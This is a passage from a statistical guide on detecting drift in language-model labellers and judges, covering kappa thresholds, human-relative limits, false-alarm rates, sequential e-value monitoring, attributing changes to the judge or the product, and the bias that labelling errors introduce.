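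*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a page from the University of York, says that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A project can therefore base its floor for kappa on the error rates it can tolerate instead of a verbal scale. Suppose it needs a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 95%. By the formula in the section on base rates, this requirement gives a floor of 0.80 on a balanced audit set and 0.58 on a set with 5% positives.

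A floor is most useful at the start, for deciding whether to use the labeller. It detects drift poorly, because a labeller that starts at 0.85 can drop to 0.71 and still be above a floor of 0.70.

### Limits on the change from the baseline

To detect drift, the limit has to apply to the change. Camuffo and colleagues recommend these defaults:

| Change in kappa from the baseline, up or down | Verdict | Action |
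|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | Pass | Continue with the new configuration |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.10 | Warning | Investigate the causes and consider recalibration |
| 0.10 or more | Fail | Do not proceed; find the cause or return to the old configuration |

In the earnings-call example, the October check (0.58 against a baseline of 0.61) passed and the November check (0.53) produced a warning. A second sample log starts at 0.68. A new version of GPT-4o scores 0.65 and passes. The project then switches to Claude Sonnet 4, which scores 0.52, or 0.16 below the starting score, and the project returns to GPT-4o.

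The rule compares a labeller with its own past results, so it doesn't penalise the labeller for a difficult task. But Camuffo and colleagues give no derivation for 0.05 and 0.10, and the rule has several gaps that a project should close before adopting it.

Because the rule uses the absolute change, it also fails large improvements. A rise from 0.61 to 0.72 gets the same result as a fall from 0.61 to 0.50. This can be reasonable in the middle of a study, since even a better labeller creates a break between the old labels and the new ones. But the project should return to the old version after a large fall, whereas it can adopt the new version after a large rise if it also re-labels the earlier texts. A preregistered plan can therefore list falls and rises separately.

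The appendix has conflicting instructions for the warning band. The table above allows a project to keep the new configuration while it investigates, but another rule in the same appendix allows it to continue only if the change is below 0.05, and otherwise requires it to pause or go back. After the November check, labelling could therefore continue under the table but would have to stop under the other rule. Pausing is safer, because labels assigned during an investigation may have to be thrown away. If the labelling can't wait, the plan should at least require the project to mark those labels so it can find them later.

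A change of exactly 0.05 is a warning, but a script would pass 0.61 − 0.56 because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives a result slightly below 0.05. On a balanced set with two labels, counting the net number of items gained or lost avoids this problem.

The limits also depend on the base rate. On a set with 5% positives, a labeller that starts with 90% sensitivity and specificity fails the 0.10 limit on the change in kappa if its specificity drops to 85%, but its sensitivity could drop to about 68% before it failed. A team that mainly fears missed positives should therefore set a separate limit on sensitivity and make sure the audit set has enough positives to measure it.

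For the ICC and the Brier score, Camuffo and colleagues say only "similar thresholds". This doesn't work for the Brier score, whose range depends on the base rate. On a set with 5% positives, a perfect labeller scores 0 and one that ignores the text and always answers 5% scores 0.0475. A labeller could therefore go from perfect to ignoring the text and still pass a limit of 0.05 on the change in score. On a balanced set, always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a change of 0.05 is only a fifth of the difference between that and a perfect score. Dividing the change by $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, at least puts the two sets on the same scale by turning it into a change in the skill score.

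The same change can be a pass, a warning or a fail depending on which version of the ICC is used. When the labeller in the earlier example began to score everything half a point higher, the consistency ICC did not change (pass), the absolute-agreement ICC for single items fell by 0.07 (warning), and the absolute-agreement ICC for document averages fell by 0.19 (fail). A shift of 0.2 points lowers the absolute-agreement ICC for single items by only 0.01, so it passes even on that version. A limit on the average difference between labeller and consensus is more useful for detecting such shifts than any limit on the ICC.

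### Limits relative to human raters

A third approach bases the limits on human performance. Netflix uses language-model judges to check the short texts that explain why its app recommends a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitored these judges during a five-week test with tens of millions of members. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, and the majority rating became the reference label. The sample had fixed proportions of explanations that the judges had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected, and it was weighted towards new titles.

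The researchers then scored the judge and every human rater against the majority. They used three measures: the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones accepted, and how often the judge rejected a bad explanation for the same reason as the people. On each measure, the judge has to satisfy

$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

A lower score on any measure triggers an alert and a revision of the judge's instructions. People must approve the revision before it goes live. The test applies to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

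The limit adjusts to the difficulty of the items. If a week's explanations are hard, the raters disagree more, the band widens, and the judge isn't penalised for items that people also find hard. This is an advantage with fresh samples, where harder texts would make the judge look worse against a fixed limit. On a frozen set, where the human labels never change, the limit is a constant floor.

The weakness is that careless raters also widen the band. Suppose three raters match the majority on 96%, 94% and 92% of items. The mean is 94%, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the limit is 90%. If the third rater has a bad week and matches the majority on only 74%, the mean is 88%, the standard deviation is 12 points, and the limit drops to 64%. Even with steady raters, a standard deviation calculated from three values is very unreliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, it will fall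 between about 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value in 95% of weeks.

The rule can also be too strict, because each rater has a vote in the majority and the judge doesn't. In the earlier example, where three raters and a judge are each right 85% of the time, the judge matches the majority on about 81% of items, but each rater matches it on about 87%. With 300 items, the raters' scores would typically differ by about two points, which puts the limit near 83%, so a judge as accurate as the raters would trigger an alert more often than not. Comparing each rater with a majority that excludes that rater would remove the raters' advantage, but it needs a rule for ties.

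The judges stayed within the band in every week of the test. Kong and colleagues don't report how wide the band was, so it's hard to tell how demanding that requirement was. They acknowledge that the automatic response has never been triggered in live use. The people reading the weekly samples found problems that the three measures missed, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that share tags but come from very different cultural contexts.

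*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* handles the voting problem by leaving each annotator out in turn. It was a response to the lack of agreed criteria for a yes-or-no decision on whether a model can replace people. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For every item, compare how well the labeller and this annotator each match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the labeller does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the labeller.
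3. Test whether the labeller's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin $\varepsilon$. The margin allows for the lower cost of the labeller and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for testing several times. The labeller passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three annotators and, according to the paper, 50 to 100 items. With simple prompts, most of the six models passed on some of the ten data sets, and none passed on two others. A pass doesn't mean high accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a task with 16 kinds of relation between words, although it matched the majority of crowd workers on only 39% of items. GPT-4o failed on a task comparing chatbot conversations, despite matching the majority on 68% of items. The crowd workers in the first task agreed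 little with each other (kappa 0.26), while the second task had three experts and only 120 items.

Whether the labeller passes depends heavily on the number of items. Suppose each of three experts does strictly better than the labeller on 25% of items and strictly worse on 10%. The 15-point gap is within the 20-point margin, but 100 items are too few to show this, so the labeller fails. With 600 items, the same labeller passes. A project therefore has to fix the number of items in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding items until the labeller passes.

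*AltRA-Test* drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a margin of $0.1\,(1-R_h)$, where $R_h$ is the agreement among the people alone. The margin is 0.04 when $R_h$ is 0.60 and 0.01 when it is 0.90. This test is better supported by evidence than most limits in this field. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the labellers that were better than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. On a set of images with known answers, it accepted eight of the nine model set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

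The oldest of these rules come from essay scoring. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), of the testing company ETS, recommended accepting automated scores only under several conditions:

- The quadratic weighted kappa and the correlation with human scores are at least 0.70.
- Neither is more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The average automated score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, or 0.10 within subgroups of test-takers.

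The limit on averages is the most useful part for tracking. The shift of 0.2 points hardly affects the ICC, but it equals 0.18 standard deviations, so it would fail that limit. The floor of 0.70 depends on the scale and the range of essays as much as any other floor does.

The result also depends on which human ratings the labeller is compared with. In the study of depression ratings, the psychiatrists' kappas with one another were 0.77 to 0.78. Llama 4's kappa was 0.70 with their average and 0.60 with their majority. If those kappas used quadratic weights, Llama 4 would meet the first two kappa limits against the average and miss both against the majority. The ETS rules compare two raters with each other and the machine with one rater, so a labeller scored against a consensus has an unfair advantage.

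Apart from the limit on averages, all of these test whether the labeller is good enough and can miss drift. A labeller that starts out clearly better than the annotators and declines to their level passes both before and after the decline. A project that reports trends over time also needs a limit on how much the labeller changes.

### Choosing limits by their error rates

A limit on change can trigger a false warning or miss a real fall, and the project can calculate how often each will happen. For example, suppose an audit set has 400 items and two equally common labels, and an update changes 10% of the model's labels. Each net gain or loss of one agreement with the human consensus changes kappa by 0.005, so a change of 0.05 is ten net items and 0.10 is twenty. The standard error of the change, from the formula in the previous section, is $2\sqrt{0.10/400}$ = 0.032.

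If the update has made the labeller neither better nor worse, kappa still moves by 0.05 or more about 13% of the time. (The plain normal approximation gives 11%, because it ignores that kappa moves in steps and that a change of exactly 0.05 counts.) It moves by 0.10 or more only 0.2% of the time. If kappa has truly fallen by 0.10, the check gives at least a warning about 95% of the time and a fail about half the time. The same limits on other set sizes, again with a flip rate of 10%, give:

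| Items | No real change: warning or fail | No real change: fail | True fall of 0.10: warning or fail | True fall of 0.10: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 15% | 79% | 56% |
| 400 | 13% | 0.2% | 95% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99% | 52% |

More items make the false alarms disappear, but the last column stays close to half. A limit equal to the change it is meant to catch will catch it only about half the time, however large the audit set is, because the measured change is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Catching a fall of 0.10 reliably takes a lower limit, such as 0.05 with 400 items. The *warning* therefore protects the project against a fall of 0.10, which is another reason to pause after one.

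With 400 items, a true fall of 0.05 triggers a warning or a fail only about half the time. If a fall of that size would matter, the project needs more items or a warning limit set at a smaller fall.

The calculation assumes a flip rate, which nobody knows before the update. With 400 items, the share of false warnings is under 0.1% at a flip rate of 2% and about 29% at a flip rate of 20%. The project can therefore preregister a formula and calculate the limit from the flips it observes. For example, it could warn when the fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which keeps false warnings near 5% at any flip rate. When few labels flip, this limit is small (0.023 at a flip rate of 2%), so it makes sense to require a minimum fall as well.

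### How costs move the limits

An equal balance between false warnings and missed falls is right only if both are equally costly, after allowing for how often each kind of update occurs. Suppose a share $p$ of updates brings a true fall of size $\Delta$ and the rest bring no change. An unnecessary investigation costs $F$, a missed fall costs $M$, and the standard error is $\sigma$. The limit with the lowest expected cost is then

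$$L = \frac{\Delta}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,M}$$

At this limit, ignoring a fall of exactly that size has the same expected cost as investigating it. The first term puts the limit halfway between no change and the fall that matters. The second lowers it when missed falls are common or expensive and raises it when investigations are. With $\Delta$ = 0.10 and 400 items, $\sigma^2/\Delta$ is 0.01. If one update in ten brings a real fall and an investigation takes one day of work, the best limits are:

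| Cost of a missed fall | Warning limit | False warnings | Missed falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.065 | 2% | 13% |
| 9 days | 0.050 | 6% | 6% |
| 20 days | 0.042 | 9% | 3% |
| 100 days | 0.026 | 21% | 1% |

The first row suits a researcher who could re-label the corpus over a weekend. A company whose judge decides which model outputs reach the public is closer to the last row, and should expect to investigate a fifth of its harmless updates. With 1,000 items, the same four costs give limits between 0.040 and 0.056, so the choice of limit depends less on guesses about costs when the audit set is larger.

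These guesses will be rough, and real updates come in more than two sizes. The formula is still useful because a team has to state how bad a missed fall would be in order to use it. A limit of 0.05 is the best choice when a missed fall is nine times as bad as an investigation and one update in ten is bad. Anyone who adopts the default implicitly accepts roughly those assumptions.

One type of error can also do more harm than another. When Netflix tuned its judges' instructions, it gave the share of bad explanations rejected three times the weight of the share of good ones accepted. Members see a bad explanation that the judge accepts, while the system revises or drops a good one that the judge rejects. Kappa has no such weights, so a project in this position should set separate limits for sensitivity and specificity, with a tighter limit on the more harmful error.

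### Combining kappa, the ICC and the Brier score

Some labellers return a category, a numeric score and a probability for the same item, so their audits produce a kappa, an intraclass correlation and a Brier score. The plan then needs a rule for cases where these statistics don't all fall in the same pass, warning or fail range.

If a change in any of the three measures can trigger a warning, and each has a 5% false-warning rate with independent errors, the chance of at least one false warning is 14%. Dividing the 5% among the three keeps that chance at 5% or less, but in the example with 400 items, it raises the fall in kappa needed for a warning from 0.052 to 0.067. The chance of detecting a true fall of 0.10 then drops from 94% to 85%.

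Requiring all three measures to change is worse, because each detects things that the others can't. The update that raised a labeller's confidence from 80% to 99% without changing any labels would never trigger this rule, because kappa stays the same.

The primary statistic should depend on how the project uses the labels, and only that statistic can fail the labeller. The others can only raise a warning. The primary statistic is kappa for a project that counts labels, the average difference for one that averages scores (with the ICC as a check on the errors for single items), and the Brier score for one that sends uncertain items to people. With 400 items, the rise in confidence increases the Brier score by 0.036, which is almost five standard errors. This should be a fail in a project that relies on confidence to find errors, but a project that only counts labels can note the warning and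 continue.

For a project that counts labels and has 400 balanced items, the limits might look like this:

| Statistic | Warning | Fail | False warnings at a flip rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa (primary) | Fall of 0.05 or more | Fall of 0.10 or more | 7% |
| ICC(A,1) | Fall whose 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero | None | 2.5% |
| Brier score | Rise of 0.02 or more | None | About 0.4% |

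The false-warning rate for kappa is half of the earlier 13% because only falls count here. The rate for the Brier score assumes that the squared errors vary as much between runs as they did in the confidence example. Together, the three limits raise a false warning in at most about 10% of checks. If that is too many for the project, the team should change the limits before the next update and record the date and reason.

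## Repeated checks and finding what caused a change

The error rates in the previous section apply to a single check. If a project checks its labeller every month, and the checks are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The real figure is somewhat lower because the checks share a baseline and an audit set, but it is still far above 5%.

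A labeller that always returns the same labels cannot cause a false alarm on a frozen set. False alarms come from random variation between runs and from updates that do no harm overall but happen to lower agreement on the audit items.

### Why repeating a valid test raises false alarms

A team that runs a judge all day may test it after every new result, each time on all the results so far. *Peeking*, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it, means stopping as soon as the p-value falls below the limit. Each look shares most of its data with the one before, so false alarms build up more slowly than with independent tests, but they still build up. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, simulated studies with no real effect and 100 looks at the data. In 37.6% of them, the p-value fell below 0.05 at some point. (With 100 independent tests,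 the figure would be 99%.)

If the team knows how many checks it will make, it can divide the false-alarm rate among them. For four quarterly checks, a 5% rate becomes 1.25% per check. With 400 balanced items and a flip rate of 10%, this raises the fall in kappa needed for a warning from 0.052 to 0.071 and lowers the chance of detecting a true fall of 0.10 from 94% to 82%. Clinical trials divide the rate unevenly. One common design requires p < 0.005 halfway through and about p < 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. Unplanned checks, such as one made after a user complains, can raise the overall rate above 5%.

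*E-values* allow any number of unplanned checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains them as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the odds are fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A team can therefore check after every result, raise an alarm at 20 units, and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no real effect, checking after every ten respondents from 100 up to 2,500. A test of this kind kept its false-positive rate below 5%, while ordinary tests on the same schedule gave far too many false positives.

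For a sample size fixed in advance, a test that remains valid at every look cannot have more power than the best test designed for that size, and in practice it has less. A project that runs its audit set twice a year is better off splitting the 5% significance level between two ordinary tests.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

When a judge grades a product, scores can drop because either the product or the judge changed. Kong and colleagues suggest that a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass indicates a problem with the model that writes Netflix's explanations. But a stricter judge would cause the same drop, as MagicSchool found when a vendor upgraded the model behind its judge.

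*Who Drifted* separates the two causes by mixing frozen items into the stream of outputs that the judge grades. Only a change in the judge can move the scores on those items. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score the frozen items, and so does the judge. If the judge gives an item the score $y$ and people give it $h$, both between 0 and 1, the gap is $g = (y-h+1)/2$. A gap of 0.5 means that the scores match. The average gap over the whole set is the baseline $g_0$.
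2. At every fifth position in the stream, the software draws one frozen item at random, and the current judge scores it again.
3. The new gap settles a bet. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, the money is multiplied by $1+\lambda(g_0-g)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier gaps. A second bet covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.
4. With five scoring criteria there are ten bets, and an alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100 units. Each has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so if the judge hasn't changed, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 10%.
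5. A separate monitor watches the product's scores. If the frozen items raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor does (the *guard window*), the verdict is that the judge has changed. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, or the frozen items follow too late, the verdict is that the product has changed.

For example, suppose the judge becomes stricter by 0.15, so that the gap falls by 0.075. If every gap were this size and $\lambda$ were 1, each bet would multiply the money by 1.075, and the total would pass 100 units after 64 bets. With one bet every five items, that takes 320 items.

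The paper tests the method on two datasets with human scores, AI assistants' answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries of online posts (TL;DR). Each run is a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300, and there are 60 runs per condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which makes most scores slightly more lenient. The number of runs that detected the change depended heavily on the frozen items:

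| Frozen items | How often the judge re-scores one | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th position | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8th position | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5th position | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The size of the set and the rate of re-scoring change together, so the table can't show which matters more. The rate probably does, because the judge re-scores frozen items about 180 times after the change in the last row and only 45 times in the first. Even in the best condition, detection took about 500 items, 100 of them re-scored. A team that suspects an update can get an answer sooner by re-running the whole frozen set at once. The 60 runs differ only in their random draws, so they show how reliably the method detects this particular update but give little evidence of how many others it would catch.

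On streams where nothing changed, the betting method raised a false alarm in 3% of runs on both datasets. A z-test on the most recent gaps, repeated at the 5% level after each re-scored item, raised one in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. The paper calls this test the industry default. A fairer comparison is with the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, with its threshold tuned on separate streams. Its false alarm rates were 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the new Gemini version in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

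The new version was mostly more lenient, and the product monitor only reacts to falling scores, so a wrong attribution to the product was unlikely in that test. A stricter scoring prompt is a harder test because it lowers the product's scores. With 200 frozen items and a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 of 120 on TL;DR. A window of 300 items reduced these counts to 10 and 0. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and the method counts "judge" as the right verdict there too. A "judge" verdict therefore means only that the team can't trust the product's scores until it has dealt with the judge, and the product may have declined too.

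With too few frozen items, the method can misidentify the cause of a change as well as miss changes. When the researcher lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used 50 frozen items at the slowest rate, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which only the judge had changed. A team that acted on this result would have rolled back the product unnecessarily.

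The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the baseline gap is exact. That is true of stored scores, but a live judge's scores vary between runs, so a baseline from a single run will be slightly wrong. With long enough monitoring, even a small error can set off a false alarm, which is another reason to average several baseline runs.

Finally, the method tracks the average gap, not kappa. When the new Gemini version replaced the old one, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008 on the 0–1 scale, but the two judges gave the same score to just 70% of answers. Across all criteria and both changes, exact agreement between the old and new judges ranged from 26% to 84%. These figures compare the judges with each other, not with people, and some scores would probably have changed between two runs of the old judge too. Even so, a project that uses individual labels cannot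 rely on a stable average.

The same bets could track agreement instead, with each label scored 1 if it matches the consensus and 0 if not. But agreement can stay the same while the labels change.

### What an unchanged kappa can hide

Two versions of a labeller that are each right on 80 of 100 items can differ on anywhere from 0 to 40 labels. Their labels are identical if they make the same 20 mistakes, and differ on 40 items if they have no mislabelled items in common.

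Suppose that 50 of the 100 items are positive. The old version's 20 errors are all false positives, and the new version's are all false negatives:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 30 |
| False positives | 20 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 20 |
| True negatives | 30 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Items labelled positive | 70% | 30% |

If the project tracks hate speech over time and the provider updates the model in June, the project's chart will show hate speech falling from 70% to 30% of posts, even though the real share stays at 50% and every kappa in the log is 0.60.

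Kappa misses this because agreement depends on the *sum* of the two kinds of error, while the measured positive rate $q$ depends on their *difference*. With $FP$ false positives, $FN$ false negatives, $n$ items and a base rate of $b$,

$$1-P_o=\frac{FP+FN}{n}, \qquad q-b=\frac{FP-FN}{n}$$

The 40% flip rate and the 40-point fall in the share of positive labels would both reveal the change, and neither takes extra work to measure. If the flip rate is high but the share of positive labels hasn't moved, the errors have shifted to other items in both directions. That has little effect on an overall count, but it can invalidate a comparison between groups.

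### Errors that bias later estimates

Researchers seldom stop at a count. They relate the labels to other variables, such as the platform, the author's party or the date. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show what labelling errors do to such an analysis. Suppose a regression should find the effect $\beta$ of a variable on the true label. With the model's labels in place of the true ones, it finds

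$$\hat\beta = \beta + \lambda_{\text{error}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{error}}$ is the result of regressing the labelling *errors* on the same variable. If the errors are unrelated to the variable, $\lambda_{\text{error}}$ is zero and the estimate is right on average. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and a larger corpus doesn't remove the bias.

For example, take two platforms of equal size on which 20% of posts are hateful. The labeller is right on 95% of posts on both, but its errors are all false positives on the first platform and all false negatives on the second. The measured shares are therefore 25% and 15%. The labeller's errors create the whole ten-point difference, although kappa for the combined corpus is 0.84. If an update reverses the errors, the second platform appears to have more hateful posts than the first, and kappa is still 0.84.

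Camuffo and colleagues write that a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. That slightly overstates the risk for this kind of comparison, since with two groups of equal size the false difference can't exceed ten percentage points. But if the second platform supplied only a tenth of the posts and all the errors fell there, half of its labels would be wrong, and the false difference could reach 50 points.

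Drift makes this problem hard to avoid because the date is one of the variables. If the labeller changes halfway through a study, its errors are likely to be related to time, and every trend in the results will include the effect of that change.

Evenly spread errors still cause bias when the label is the *explanatory* variable, for example in a study of whether hateful posts get more replies. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) simulates this with two equally common labels and a true effect of 1.0. Labels that were right 85% of the time gave an average estimate of 0.70, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in only 32% of runs. With 96% accuracy, the average estimate was 0.93. In this balanced case, the expected estimate is the true effect multiplied by kappa, which is 0.70 for labels that are 85% right. A fall in kappa from 0.60 to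 0.50 would therefore make it look as if the effect itself had weakened.

Such biases are common. Ludwig and colleagues had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to the companies' later share prices. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested 2,361 hypotheses on 37 labelling tasks and found that labelling errors led to wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases, even with capable models.

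Ludwig and colleagues propose correcting $\hat\beta$ by having people label a random sample of the corpus, estimating $\lambda_{\text{error}}$ on that sample, and subtracting it from $\hat\beta$. They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, using 5,000 bills at a time with human labels for 250 of them. Most uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 worked similarly well.

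An audit set can also serve as this sample only if it is a random draw from the corpus, or if the analysis weights its items to match the corpus. The correction applies to only one version of the labeller, so after an update the new version has to label the sample, but the human labels can stay the same.

### Finding the cause

When a check raises a warning, it makes sense to begin with the cheapest explanations and call in people last.

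To re-run a check, somebody first confirms that the audit file still has its original fingerprint and that the prompt and settings match the log. They also check the script that reads the answers, because a new model version may put its label in a sentence that the script can't interpret. The labeller and, if it is still available, the old version then each label the set at least twice more. The plan should say in advance that the average of all runs counts. Otherwise people will tend to re-run only the failed checks, and to stop once one passes.

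Other tests can check whether the model itself has changed without using labels. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" several times, record the probabilities for the first token of its reply, and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of extra training, and hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 model services for more than four months. The 14 services hosted by Fireworks had nine likely changes in total, or about 2.2 per service per year.

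One test for detecting model changes works only where the service returns token probabilities, which 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test for users with only black-box access to the model. Neither test shows whether a change matters for a project's labels, since even new hardware may set off an alarm. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run the audit set early, but not to withdraw a labeller.

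The team compares the flip rate (the share of labels that changed) since the baseline with the flip rate between two runs of the current version. If the two rates are about equal, the warning was probably noise.

The full confusion table of old labels against new ones shows which categories the labels moved between. If nearly all the changed labels went from "safe" to "unsafe", the labeller has become stricter. If the changes are concentrated in one pair of categories, the new version probably interprets that part of the codebook differently.

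When several things changed at once, the team has to separate their effects. Cheng and colleagues compare only configurations that differ in a single component (the guidelines, the human reference, the prompt or the model). If both the model and the prompt are new, this means running all four combinations of old and new on the audit set. All four are needed to show whether a prompt suits one model but not the other.

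The next step is to compare flips and errors across subgroups defined by language, text length, source and date, and between clear and borderline items. A change can be confined to one topic, and *Who Drifted* warns that its method, which pools all topics, is weaker at detecting such changes. But in a subgroup of 20 items, one label shifts the flip or error rate by five percentage points, and searching many subgroups is another form of repeated testing. An apparent change in a subgroup therefore needs confirmation on new items from the same subgroup.

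In the last step, people relabel the items whose labels changed, without seeing any earlier labels. Including some unchanged items shows whether the annotators' standard has moved. Relabelling matters even when kappa has risen, because a new model may agree more with the consensus by repeating its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in a task on the intent of customer-service messages, where most models agreed more with less trained annotators than with the experts who had helped write the guidelines.

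Reading the items can also show that the guidelines need revising. In Netflix's weekly reviews, Kong and colleagues found explanations that met every required criterion but were still confusing. In other cases, the right label depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Netflix responds by rewriting the labelling guidelines, which changes the instructions for both the raters and the judge.

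### Responding to a change

Each response suits a different diagnosis:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The file, settings or answer-reading script was at fault | Fix it and repeat the check |
| The flip rate is no higher than between two runs of the same version | Keep the labeller and average more runs next time |
| The labeller has become stricter or more lenient across the board | Roll back, or recalibrate |
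| The labeller has become worse on one kind of text | Roll back, or have people label that kind |
| People prefer the new labels | Adopt the new version, relabel the corpus and set a new baseline |
| People now apply a different definition | Relabel the audit set and set a new baseline |

Rolling back is the simplest response if the old version still exists. Netflix keeps the previous version of a judge's instructions for this purpose. A rollback only fixes future labels, so the project still has to find and relabel the texts it labelled since the last passed check.

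Recalibration works for uniform shifts. If every score has gone up by half a point, subtracting half a point repairs the average. For two labels, a project that only needs the share of positives can correct it with the sensitivity and specificity from the audit:

$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example where the measured rate fell from 70% to 30%, this correction gives (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(1.00 + 0.60 − 1) = 50% for the old version and (0.30 + 1.00 − 1)/(0.60 + 1.00 − 1) = 50% for the new one. It doesn't correct individual labels, and here it multiplies the sampling error in the measured share by 1.7. It also fails if the labeller's error rates in the corpus differ from those in the audit set.

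Relabelling the whole corpus with one model version is often the best choice for research, because the same version then labels every text, whatever its date. At the price in *Who Drifted*, about 0.16 cents for a text of roughly 600 tokens, relabelling 100,000 texts costs $156. A project that can't relabel everything should at least have both versions label the same sample of texts from each period, to show how much of a trend comes from the update.

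The project can set a new baseline once it has decided to accept a change. It should also keep the original baseline in the log so that it can detect gradual decline.

### Replacing a retired model

Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chat interface in 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in 2026. They recommend choosing an open-weight backup while the original still works, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

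In their procedure, the original model and the candidate backups label the same items, and the researchers record whether each label matches the experts' consensus. A logistic regression then estimates how much more or less likely each backup is to match than the original. It treats the models' labels for the same item as related, because an item that is hard for one model is often hard for the others. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, the researchers accept the backup.

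The analysis covers five tasks on which a closed model did best, and each had at least one open-weight model with no detectable difference from it. This is encouraging, but the models' kappas can still differ substantially. On the customer-service task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.43 with the experts, while the best open-weight model had 0.25. The regression compares exact matches instead of kappa, which partly explains why it can miss such a gap. A drop of 0.18 would fail the limits that Camuffo and colleagues recommend for any update.

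A small sample can also easily miss a real difference. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The project first decides what difference would be too small to matter, such as five percentage points of accuracy, and accepts the backup only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of items. With 200 items, the interval extends 5.2 points in each direction, so the backup would fail even if the two models had the same observed accuracy. The project needs about 690 items for an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equally accurate.

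The two models can be equally accurate and still make the offsetting errors described above. A project should therefore also compare their confusion tables and, if it reports trends, label some texts from every period with both models. It has to do this while the old model is still available.

### Watching unlabelled texts between human checks

People can't label a fresh sample of texts every day. In *When Can We Trust AI Coding of Student-Generated Text?*, Li, Mason and colleagues instead monitor new texts with a committee of three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1). The models label nursing students' reflections on simulated care for the presence or absence of each of nine activities, such as gathering information or communicating with the patient.

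Each model labels a text several times, for example ten, and may flag an answer as uncertain. A "present" counts as 1, an "absent" as 0 and a flagged answer as 0.5. Averaging over the runs and then over the models gives a committee score $\hat p$ for each text. The researchers track three quantities:

- the agreement among the three models' final labels (Krippendorff's alpha)
- the average *entropy*, $H=-\hat p\log_2\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log_2(1-\hat p)$, which is 0 when the committee is unanimous and certain and 1 when $\hat p$ is 0.5
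- the *borderline rate*, the share of texts with $\hat p$ between 0.35 and 0.65

For four activities that students describe openly, agreement was above 0.87 on both a test set with human labels and the unlabelled texts. For time management, agreement fell from 0.74 on the test set to 0.64 on the unlabelled texts, while the borderline rate rose from 4% to 11%. The researchers take this as a sign that the definition of time management needs to be improved.

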